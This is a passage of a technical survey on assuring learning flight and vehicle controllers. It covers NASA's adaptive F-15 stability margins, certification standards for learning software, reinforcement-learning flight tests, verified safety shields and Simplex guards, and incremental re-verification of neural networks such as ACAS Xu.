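The test aircraft also had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, which moved in response to the angle of attack. Engineers could make the aircraft progressively less stable by multiplying that response by a negative number. Bosworth measured the effect with two standard margins. The gain margin is how far the strength of the control loop can fall before the aircraft becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much delay can be added to the loop before that happens, expressed as an angle.

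| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, no learning | Gain margin, learning | Phase margin, no learning | Phase margin, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB (a 46% fall) | 6.3 dB (52%) | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB (30%) | 6.5 dB (53%) | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB (25%) | 4.6 dB (41%) | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB (18%) | 5.0 dB (44%) | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB (7%) | not yet flown | 12° | not yet flown |

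Learning clearly helped here, most of all in the largest failure flown with the network on. The aircraft also followed the reference model more closely, but not closely enough to meet the project's target.

These margins describe a system with constant weights, so Bosworth had to fix each weight at its average value during the measurement. The weights did not always settle in flight. With the multiplier at −1.5, the pilot repeated a test that involves moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and the weights kept changing and one reached its limit.

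After the second test, the aircraft followed the reference model even more closely. But the learning had also strengthened the control loop, which reduced a different margin, the one against excessive response at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that further strengthening could eventually make the control system interact with vibrations in the airframe. The learning law responds only to tracking error and doesn't measure stability margin, so it would start to correct the problem only once the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth suggests adding the stability margin to the learning algorithm, or letting the reference model adapt so that the aircraft could follow it more easily.

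### Why adaptive controllers lacked certification

Some risks are acceptable for a research aircraft in restricted airspace but not for an airliner. Jacklin reported in 2008 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace. Airliners used a limited substitute called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate sets of gains for particular speeds, altitudes and configurations, verify each set in advance, and program the computer to switch between them. This works only for conditions they have foreseen, and damage can take too many forms to list.

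Jacklin compared adaptive controllers with DO-178B, the standard that the FAA then used for flight software. It describes how developers should specify, build and test software, and it has no special rules for software that learns. Jacklin summarised it in 25 topics and judged that six are harder for adaptive software:

- defining the performance requirements
- defining the software requirements and the more detailed ones derived from them
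- writing the verification plan
- writing the test cases and procedures
- planning for certification
- collecting records over the software's life cycle

Requirements for a learning controller are hard to write. Engineers specify a conventional controller by its gain and phase margins, but these have no fixed meaning when the gains keep changing. To verify the network, they would have to show that it learns correctly and quickly enough. A test cannot simply compare the network's weights with a correct set, because several sets may work equally well, or none may work.

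Calm flight is also a problem because the errors are tiny when the controller is already performing well. They may be mostly sensor noise, and a network that learns from noise can drift away from a good solution. Engineers can add small deliberate movements, which give the network better data but make control less precise, or they can stop the learning when errors are small. NASA used dead zones to stop the learning, and the F-15 flights showed the drawback of this approach.

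DO-178B also calls for developers to define their tests before writing any code, but engineers find suitable learning rates largely by trial and error. The standard favours backup systems that calculate the same answer by different methods, but two learning controllers might take different paths to the same result, and a computer comparing them could not detect whether one had failed.

Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin agreed that they could produce all the required documents, but said neither they nor the FAA could judge whether the contents were adequate. Testing alone would hardly be enough. Jacklin notes that certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, on a system that did not change during the trials.

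According to Jacklin, developers could either give the controller a narrower task, which would make its requirements easier to test, or monitor it in flight. NASA had already developed a monitor that estimates how far to trust a network's output as the network learns. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) reached a similar view about narrow tasks in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report. They found it extremely difficult to decide how the rules apply to adaptive systems in general, but possible to do so for one particular system.

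### Reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation

The German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology have since tested a controller that begins with no model of its aircraft. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes flights in a Cessna Citation II business jet in November 2022 and August 2023. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that keep a numerical penalty low. Here the penalty combined tracking error with the size of the control movements.

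For the first 20 to 25 seconds of a trial, the system made preset movements of the control surfaces and fitted a simple model to the aircraft's response. It used this model to estimate the future penalty for its actions, and chose surface movements that reduced that penalty. In the first trials, it stopped learning before the final stage. From the third trial in August, it kept learning throughout. After each trial, the team erased everything the system had learned, so every trial began from the same starting point.

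*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adds a third set of flights, from December 2023. Of 36 trials in all, 29 met the team's criteria. In two of the seven failures, the learned model had inverted parameters. In three others, all in roll, the aircraft either left level flight or responded with oscillations.

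The remaining two failures occurred when the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was learning. The controller handled moving the flaps to 15 degrees and back, and lowering and raising the landing gear. It also handled flaps that were already at 40 degrees before learning began, though with slight oscillation. This suggests that a large change partway through learning caused more trouble than the 40-degree setting itself.

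The learned values did not exist before the flights, so the team checked the learning procedure instead. A search program varied properties such as the aircraft's balance and the effectiveness of its controls, looking for the combination that made the controller perform worst. The engineers then adjusted the learning settings for the worst combination found, though the search could have missed a worse one.

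The tests could not reveal the kind of pilot-induced oscillation that affected NASA's F-15, because the controller handled only one axis at a time and followed computer-generated commands. The team left four of its 15 requirements untested: turbulence and wind, the detailed quality of the response, engine failure, and handling qualities.

### Aviation rules on learning in flight

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes learning before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to learn during use, and calls for separate methods of assurance. Developers can provide assurance for learned AI during design and validation. Learning AI may adapt in ways that reduce its performance and weaken its original safety profile, the agency warns in a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI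 safety in aircraft*.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Konatala and colleagues say it covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones such as their own controller.

The industry's draft standard is stricter about learning in flight. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft by the two bodies writing it, describes a first issue limited to supervised learning that ends before deployment. The draft explicitly excludes online learning to limit risk. It also applies only up to assurance level C, two levels below the one for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A controller like the F-15's would therefore fall outside the standard because it learns in flight, and probably also because it would need a higher assurance level.

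In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026 and to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. EUROCAE lists a draft study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

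## A cruise controller that learns behind a verified guard

The F-15's flight limits did not depend on the network's weights, but they let some simulated faults through. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) backs a guard of this kind with a mathematical proof. Its method, justified speculative control, lets a cruise controller learn by trial and error while choosing only from actions that the proof allows. Changes to the learner's parameters cannot invalidate the proof, because it does not depend on the learner. The proof does depend on a model of how the cars move, so the method also checks that the model still fits.

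### How the guard works

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to that of the car in front. The safety property is that the two never collide. Fulton and Platzer model the system as a loop in which the controller picks an acceleration and the cars then move, according to differential equations, for at most T seconds. Like Gordon's plans, their modeled controller lists the allowed actions without specifying which one to take. Engineers can use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the cars never collide, whichever allowed actions the controller picks.

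A further tool turns the proof into two tests that run while the car drives. The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is on the allowed list. The model monitor checks whether the equations can explain the car's last movement. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The model monitor compares the last movement with the equations.
2. If they agree, the learner chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor.
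3. If they disagree, the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe.
4. The car moves, and the learner updates itself from the result.

The main theorem is that every state the car reaches, including during training, is safe if the real environment behaves as modeled. It holds for any learning algorithm.

### Approaching a stationary obstacle

The calculation is simplest when the obstacle doesn't move. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the rule for a train that must stop before a fixed point, and it applies equally to a car. At speed v, with acceleration A, braking B and at most T seconds between decisions, the guard permits acceleration only if

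gap ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

Take a car at 20 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 5 m/s² and decide every 0.5 s:

1. Accelerating for 0.5 s covers 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5²/2 = 10.25 m.
2. The car is then travelling at 21 m/s.
3. Stopping from that speed takes 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 m.
4. The guard therefore permits acceleration only if the gap is at least 54.35 m. Otherwise the car brakes.

The proof relies on one condition, that the gap is at least the current stopping distance, v²/2B. Braking preserves this condition because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Accelerating preserves it whenever the rule above allows acceleration. Therefore, if the condition holds at the start, it holds after every step.

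Suppose the gap is 60 m and the learner accelerates. Half a second later, the gap is 49.75 m and the speed is 21 m/s. Accelerating again would require a gap of 59.15 m, so the guard makes the car brake. It would do the same if the learner's weights were random numbers.

### Few crashes, but little useful driving

Fulton and Platzer tested the method with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. After training, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking could not prevent a crash. A run could end in a crash, loss of the leading car, or steady following.

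| Training steps | Guarded: crash | Guarded: fell behind | Guarded: steady | Unguarded: crash | Unguarded: fell behind | Unguarded: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The guard eliminated crashes, but even after the longest training the car fell behind from 96% of the starting states. According to the paper's text, the guarded learner fell behind less often than the unguarded one, but this contradicts the paper's table. The guarded learner did follow steadily from more starting states, 473 compared with 72 for the unguarded one.

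The proof allows the car to fall behind, and the paper points out that a controller that always widens the gap would satisfy it. The guard ensures safety, but useful driving depends on the learner, which had learned very little about how to do this in the experiment.

### Simplex, shielding and online retraining

An older design, the Simplex architecture, switches between two whole controllers. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a fast but unverified controller that normally runs the system and a simple, verified one that serves as a backup. A decision module checks each proposed action. If the action could lead, within one time step, to a state from which the simple controller cannot guarantee safety, the simple controller takes over. In the traditional version, it then stays in control permanently, even though the other controller performs better.

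Shielding instead removes individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A computer builds the shield by solving a game in which the environment makes the worst moves that a rough model allows. The shield permits only actions after which the system can still avoid every unsafe state.

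One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The learner works out how to save heating energy, which the model does not include.

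Phan and colleagues' design adds retraining to Simplex. While the simple controller is in charge, the neural network keeps proposing actions that the system doesn't carry out. The network learns from simulations of those actions, with a large penalty for unsafe ones. It regains control once the system is well clear of danger. The decision module keeps checking its actions afterwards, so safety does not depend on whether the retraining worked.

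They tried this on a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 fixed obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s it needs 0.2 m to brake, and with safety margins the guard keeps it at least 0.41 m from any obstacle. The network gets control back at 0.81 m. In 10,000 runs the guard took over in 456, which allowed about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested each version of the network alone from the same 1,000 starting points:

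| Outcome | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unsafe action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met. The obstacles never moved, so the results do not show how well the improvement would carry over to new terrain. The network still proposed an unsafe action in 8 runs, so the rover still needed its guard.

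### When the model is wrong

All these guards can fail without any fault in the learner. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². At a gap of 54.35 m, the guard permits acceleration as before. Half a second later, the car is travelling at 21 m/s, 44.1 m from the obstacle, and needs 55.1 m to stop. It brakes the whole way and still hits the obstacle at about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h).

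The model monitor would detect the problem after the first half-second of braking, when the speed has fallen by 2 m/s instead of 2.5, but by then braking can no longer prevent the collision. Such a monitor helps most when the mismatch appears while there is still room to react.

Fulton and Platzer simulated a milder mismatch by shifting the cars' relative position by 2 units with 5% probability. Between 3 and 7 starting states led the guarded learner to crash, depending on how long it had trained, compared with more than 10,500 for the unguarded learner. When they raised the probability to 50%, crashes rose to 41. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes cut the number to 34. These are test results for one simulated fault, and the theorem does not cover them.

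Designers can also build the guard for the worst case. A guard that assumes braking of 4 m/s² would require a gap of 65.4 m and be safe on both roads. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding, but consider it unavoidable where the safe actions depend on the state of the environment. They add that the model can be rough, as long as it includes everything the environment might do. Their shield's guarantees no longer hold if the environment does something the model leaves out.

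### A guard can hide a bad learner

An experiment by Phan and colleagues supports the objection of Anisimov and colleagues that a shield can hide an unsafe learner. They trained controllers to balance a pole. In one version, a filter replaced each unsafe action, and the learner trained only on the replacement. When these controllers were tested without the filter, all 1,000 runs ended in an unsafe action, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. In the other version, the learner was penalized for its own unsafe choices, and it took no unsafe actions in 1,000 runs. The results were the same for both learning algorithms tested.

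Penalties make the learner safer but don't prove that it is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, with or without penalties. An operator can also count the guard's interventions, since a rising count would show that the learner is getting worse. Anisimov and colleagues certify the learner's parameters instead, so they don't need a shield.

### A guard can block too much

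The tank's shield blocks any action that might lead to an unsafe state, however unlikely that is. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) notes that such a shield may block most actions. Tolerating a small probability of failure would let the shield allow more of them, but the paper proves that no shield can then guarantee the limit without restricting some safe policies.

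In their counterexample, an agent ends up in one of two places with equal probability, and in each it can take a safe action or a risky one that always leads to failure. The permitted probability of failure is 50%, so a policy may take the risky action in either place but not in both, which would always fail. The shield has information only about the place the agent has reached, not about what the agent would have done in the other. It therefore has to block the risky action in at least one place, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the risky action only there.

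Heck and colleagues also build shields that start strict and permit more as they record what the agent does. These shields keep their guarantee throughout, but may need a very large record before they become permissive.

### Tasks without a model

Simple physics predicts stopping distances, but many tasks have no comparable model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically, but for grid worlds that are themselves computer programs. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. They write that formal verification scales very poorly to language and vision models, and that engineers struggle to specify correct behaviour. They propose that these models assist with perception and planning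 but not control the machine directly, and that a Simplex-style guard watch over the controller that does.

A verified guard helps only where engineers can state the danger in physical terms and the guard gets reliable measurements. Fulton and Platzer assume that the system observes its full state exactly. If a neural network instead estimates the gap from camera images, the safety proof is no longer independent of learning, because an update to that network can make the guard act on a false distance.

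### Guards that learn

Researchers have recently tried to make guards less cautious by letting them learn about the environment. In Feng and colleagues' method, engineers prove the guard safe for every value of an unknown quantity within stated bounds, and the system tightens the bounds as it takes measurements. Suppose the designers know only that the car brakes at between 4 and 5 m/s². The guard initially requires a distance of 65.4 m. If measurements show that braking is at least 4.8 m/s², the required distance falls to 56.2 m without a new proof.

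Measurements contain noise, so each tightening carries a small risk of error. The system deducts that risk from a fixed budget, which limits the total probability of an unsafe outcome, and it stops tightening when the budget runs out. The learner may choose when to use the budget, but it must choose without seeing the measured values, because otherwise it could pick the readings that happened to be most permissive.

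In simulations, neither the adaptive guard nor a fixed one allowed any crashes. On tracks of unknown slope, a train earned an average score of 9.1 with the adaptive guard and 5.8 with the fixed one. Without a guard it scored 10.0 but crashed about 103 times during training. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the scores were 6.6 with the adaptive guard, 4.5 with the fixed one and 6.7 without a guard. The unguarded aircraft crashed 987 times in training and 25 times in later testing. The method requires experts to write the model and prove it sound, though 27 of the 32 proofs needed little or no human help.

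*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes less prior knowledge. The system is given the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. It estimates the probabilities as the agent explores, and recomputes the shield from the estimates. Suppose an action's risk of failure lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. The cautious shield is safer, but it can stop the agent from collecting the data that would show whether the risk is within the limit.

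The safety requirement can also change, for instance when a robot discovers new obstacles. Recomputing a shield from scratch could take dangerously long. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) avoids this delay by preparing in advance for a family of requirements and adapting quickly once the actual requirement is known.

What a guard has learned can also go out of date. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment does not change, while Feng and colleagues allow for some change if the designers can limit how fast it happens. Their train's guard treats a slope measurement as less reliable the further the train has travelled since taking it. Without a similar allowance for weather, a car that measured its brakes on a dry road would still accelerate at a gap of 56.2 m after rain began.

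## Re-checking a collision-avoidance network after its weights change

The cruise controller's guard works because a short formula separates safe actions from unsafe ones. In other systems, the neural network itself decides how to avoid a collision, so engineers have to verify the network, and verify it again whenever its weights change.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its very large table of scores. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

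One standard safety property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The property covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within stated ranges.

The ACAS Xu networks do not learn in flight, so researchers studying re-verification alter the weights deliberately and measure how much of the earlier verification they can reuse. The networks are useful for this research because each has only 300 neurons, in six layers of 50, and because their safety properties concern a real danger, mid-air collisions.

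### Branch-and-bound verification

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so the neuron is either on or off. With the state of every neuron fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to bound. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Branch and bound avoids trying them all. It calculates a cautious bound on the output over a region of inputs and splits the region only if the bound is too loose. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, give an example of a one-input network equivalent to y = max(0, x) + max(0, −2x). The input x lies between −5 and 3, and y must stay between −2 and 12.

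1. **Bound the whole region.** The first term is at most 3 and the second at most 10, so y is at most 13. This is too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 10, but the bound assumes that both terms peak at the same x.
2. **Split the region at x = −1.** Between −5 and −1, the first term is zero and y lies between 2 and 10. Between −1 and 3, the terms are at most 3 and 2, so y is at most 5.
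3. **Finish.** Both pieces satisfy the property, so the whole region does.

If a piece is still inconclusive, the verifier splits it again. If it finds an actual input that breaks the property, it stops and reports a counterexample. The splits form a tree, with the whole region at the root and the pieces that passed at the leaves.

The verifier here splits the range of an input, which works well for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so verifiers for image networks usually split on a neuron instead, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases.

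### How IVAN reuses the tree

Before 2023, complete verifiers had to start again after even a slight change to a network. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that starts from the tree from the previous proof. The tree's labels, such as "neuron 4 is on", apply to any network with the same layout, so the tree can be reused, although the old bounds cannot. The tree is of little use unless the weights are also similar. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) includes both the same layout and similar weights in its definition of incremental verification.

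Suppose an update changes the weight of −2 in the example to −2.1. The verifier can skip bounding the whole region and bound only the two pieces, where y is now at most 10.5 and 5.1. Both bounds are below 12, so the verifier proves that the property still holds in two bounding steps instead of three.

Starting from the leaves can save at most about half of the bounding steps, because a tree with n leaves has only n − 1 other nodes. It also saves the time spent choosing splits. To save more, IVAN makes the tree smaller:

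- It scores each old split by how much the bound improved in the two halves, using the smaller of the two improvements.
- If the score is below a threshold, IVAN removes the split. It keeps the branch whose bound was closer to the bound before the split, and discards the other branch.
- It averages the scores for each neuron and uses them to rank any new splits, so that the most useful ones come first.

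In a small example by Ugare and colleagues, checking from scratch takes nine bounding steps. Starting from the leaves of the old tree takes five, and starting from the leaves of the smaller tree takes three.

Removing splits cannot cause a false acceptance. Each remaining split divides its piece into two halves that together cover it, so the leaves cover the whole region. IVAN calculates new bounds for every leaf and splits further where necessary. A badly chosen tree slows verification, but the method remains sound and complete.

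Reusing conclusions from the old proof would be riskier. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of neuron states that a verifier has ruled out and skip them in later checks. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Their soundness proof requires the network to stay the same and later checks to be narrower than earlier ones. After a weight change, a combination that was impossible may become possible, and skipping it could hide a violation.

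### What IVAN saved

Ugare and colleagues changed the ACAS Xu networks by rounding their weights to a coarser number format, which makes them smaller and faster to run. With 16-bit weights, IVAN was 9.5 times faster overall than a fresh check. For the properties that needed more than a few splits, it cut the total time from 305 seconds to 32. With 8-bit weights, which are further from the originals, IVAN was 3.1 times faster.

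They also tested five image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 neurons. The property required that small changes to a picture's pixels not change its classification. Overall, IVAN was between 1.25 and 4.43 times faster than a fresh check. In the best single case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because IVAN cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28. It was slightly slower on many easy problems, but these took little time anyway.

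These results are about compression. Ugare and colleagues mention fine-tuning and repair as reasons to re-verify a network, but their main experiments include neither. The nearest substitute is a stress test that changed every weight at random by up to a given percentage. The table shows IVAN's speed relative to a fresh check, so a value below 1 means reuse was slower.

| Image network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
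|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Objects, basic | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Objects, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Objects, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 10%, reuse was slower on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues point out that even the 2% test changes a network more than compression or fine-tuning usually does. But random changes tend to cancel out, while training moves many weights in directions that change the output, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how much learning IVAN could handle.

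### Why reuse fails after a large update

In the one-input example, reusing the old pieces can take more steps than a fresh check. Suppose learning raises the weight in the first term from 1 to 3.5, so that y = max(0, 3.5x) + max(0, −2x). The maximum is now 10.5, and the property still holds. The old piece from −5 to −1 passes, but the bound on the piece from −1 to 3 rises to 12.5, so the verifier has to split that piece again, for instance at x = 1. It finishes after four bounding steps, while a fresh check that began by splitting at x = 0 would have finished after three.

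After a large update, the old tree's leaves no longer prove the property, so the verifier has to add splits below them. The tree's upper splits may also be in the wrong places, and the verifier has to work through all the pieces they create. A training step usually changes weights in many layers, unlike a change to one entry in a rover's plan, so every leaf needs a new bound.

Ugare and colleagues prove that the verifier can reuse the old tree without new splits if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough. In simplified form, the total change must be no larger than the safety margin in the old proof divided by the largest signal that can reach the last layer. With a margin of 0.5 and a maximum signal of 10, the limit is 0.05. They leave the limit for changes across the whole network to future work.

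### Finding unsafe updates sooner

An operator also needs to find out quickly when an update has broken the property. One counterexample is enough to reject the update, so the verifier can save time by first checking the leaves that seem most likely to contain one. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) describes a tool called Olive that does this. Olive starts with the leaves deepest in the old tree, where the old network was hardest to verify. Among leaves of equal depth, it checks the one with the worst bound first.

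This order can send the verifier to the wrong leaves first if the new network fails somewhere else. A second version of Olive therefore also checks some less suspicious leaves. It treats the choice of leaf as a multi-armed bandit problem, balancing returns to the most promising leaf so far against trying others.

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems. They made 15 altered versions of five image networks, which had 512 to 6,756 neurons, by deleting 0.1% to 12% of the weights or rounding the weights to 8 bits. Olive clearly outperformed IVAN when the altered network broke the property. When the property held, the two performed about equally, because a verifier then has to check every leaf regardless of order.

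Two features of the experiment favoured reuse. The researchers chose problems whose old trees were large, mostly 100 to 500 nodes, because a small tree contains little information to reuse. They also did not round the weights of the three largest networks, because rounding could change the networks' behaviour too much.

Another approach is to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* does this for networks that engineers have pruned, and perhaps retrained, after validation. Such a proof suits compression, where the behaviour should stay the same, better than learning, where the update is meant to change it.

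### Verifying a network while it learns

Wei and Liu studied a case closer to real learning. Their network uses the last three velocities of a person near a robot to predict the next three. The safety property limits the predicted velocities and how quickly they can change. The network has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and the verifier divides the network's inputs into 250 pieces.

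In the experiment, the network received a small training update at each of 100 time steps. The system must pass a check before the robot uses a prediction. If the check finds a violation, the system stops so that engineers can repair the network.

The verifier saves time by keeping the old pieces instead of splitting the inputs again. It also replaces each weight with a small range and verifies the whole range at once, so the earlier result still applies while the weights stay inside their ranges. The next case, on game agents, develops this idea further. If only the last layer changes, the verifier can store the values that reach that layer and recalculate just the final step.

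| Weights updated | Method | Average time per check | Share of inputs verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | Fresh check | 11.55 s | 93.7% |
| All layers | Keep the pieces | 3.90 s | 93.7% |
| All layers | Keep the pieces and use weight ranges | 0.43 s | 93.1% |
| Last layer only | Fresh check | 11.40 s | 94.4% |
| Last layer only | All three savings | 0.12 s | 93.7% |

The full method was about 27 times faster when all layers changed and 94 times faster when only the last layer changed. In a separate test on an image classifier, checking weight updates took 7.8 seconds instead of 74.8.

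The last column shows that even the fresh check left about 6% of the inputs inconclusive, so none of these methods proved the property for the whole region. Wei and Liu estimated the percentages by drawing random inputs and counting how many fell in a verified piece.

The updates were also tiny. The largest change was about 0.0005 per step, and the weight ranges allowed for five times that, so five of the largest steps in the same direction would reach the limit. The verifier would then need new ranges, which it can prepare in the background. Wider ranges would last longer, but they loosen the bounds and leave more inputs unverified. Wei and Liu found that the savings shrank as the weights changed faster.

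The method also handles inputs that drift while the network stays fixed. If a piece's new version lies inside the old one, the earlier result still covers it. For pieces that have grown, the verifier can use a limit on how quickly the output changes, much as Cheng and Yan did. These two techniques reduced the average check from 11.2 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

### Sharing proofs through templates

A verifier can also reuse intermediate results from inside the network. To bound the output, it computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) take a set of these ranges at one layer, prove that the remaining layers give the right answer for all values within it, and save it as a template. If the ranges from a later check fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

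Such matches can be common. Fischer and colleagues tested a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. They made a template by allowing slight changes to every pixel of an image, then allowed any change within a 2 × 2 patch of the same image. The ranges produced by the patch changes fitted inside the template 61% of the time at the first layer and 83% at the fifth.

Fischer and colleagues used templates to answer many questions about one network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that this reduced the computation needed for verification by a factor of up to 2.9. They also describe proof transfer, a 2022 extension by Ugare, Singh and Misailovic that adapts the templates for approximate versions of a network, such as one with rounded weights.

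An old template is valid for a new network only after the verifier confirms that the changed layers still give the right answer. This saves work because one such confirmation can be used for hundreds of questions. According to Ugare and colleagues, proof transfer works only for certain kinds of image change. It also relies on incomplete verifiers, which never split a region and may therefore fail to prove a property that holds.

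### The limits of proof sharing

Das and colleagues (August 2026) investigated when templates are worth using. They varied the questions but kept the weights fixed, so their results show how often templates work under easier conditions than re-verification after an update.

Under their cost model, templates can slow a verifier down because making and comparing them takes time, and a match saves only the work on the remaining layers. In a seven-layer network with a template after the third layer, if half the questions match, the verifier saves half of four-sevenths of the work, or 29%. If the templates add 10% to the work, verification is about 1.2 times faster. If nothing matches, it takes 10% longer.

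To explain the match rates, Das and colleagues measured how many neurons are stable. A neuron is stable for a given question if it stays on, or stays off, for every input the question covers. Unstable neurons loosen the bounds, and a template that covers several questions must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of them. If ten questions each have a different 5% of neurons unstable, a template for all ten must treat half the neurons as unstable and will probably be too loose to prove anything. The researchers therefore counted "jointly stable" neurons, which are stable across a given share of the questions.

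The experiments covered 12 networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons. Six classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and six classified photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). Within each group, each network was trained with a different method, from ordinary training to methods designed to make robustness provable. The tests used 100 images per network and three kinds of change: altering 1 to 30 random pixels, altering a 2 × 2 patch, and combining small rotations with changes in contrast and brightness.

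Match rates varied widely and were higher in later layers, where a match saves less work. Networks trained for provable robustness generally matched more often than the others. Match rates usually rose with the share of jointly stable neurons, but in some object classifiers, the early layers had many jointly stable neurons and few matches because the ranges differed too much from one question to the next.

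Das and colleagues then built FastCert, a tool that tries templates on 200 sample questions for each image to estimate at which layers they would save time and whether to use one, two or four at each. If none would help, it uses no templates. They compared it with the earlier practice of placing one template at each of two fixed layers. The table gives some of the results, with speeds relative to using no templates.

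| Network and training | Matches, fixed layers | Matches, FastCert | Speed, fixed layers | Speed, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, provable robustness to patches | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Digits, trained on simulated attacks | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Digits, ordinary training | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Objects, provable robustness to patches | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
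| Objects, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The full comparison covered 48 combinations of network, dataset, method of generating questions and method of calculating bounds, with 750,000 questions for each network. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed layers. It was faster in 46 combinations, equally fast in one and slightly slower in one. Where templates could not help, the fixed layers slowed verification by an average of 10.1%, compared with 1.6% for FastCert.

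The last row of the table is the least encouraging for systems that keep learning, because ordinary training on photographs produced no matches even though the weights never changed. An operator who wanted to reuse proofs this way might have to train for provable robustness at every update.

### Network size and language models

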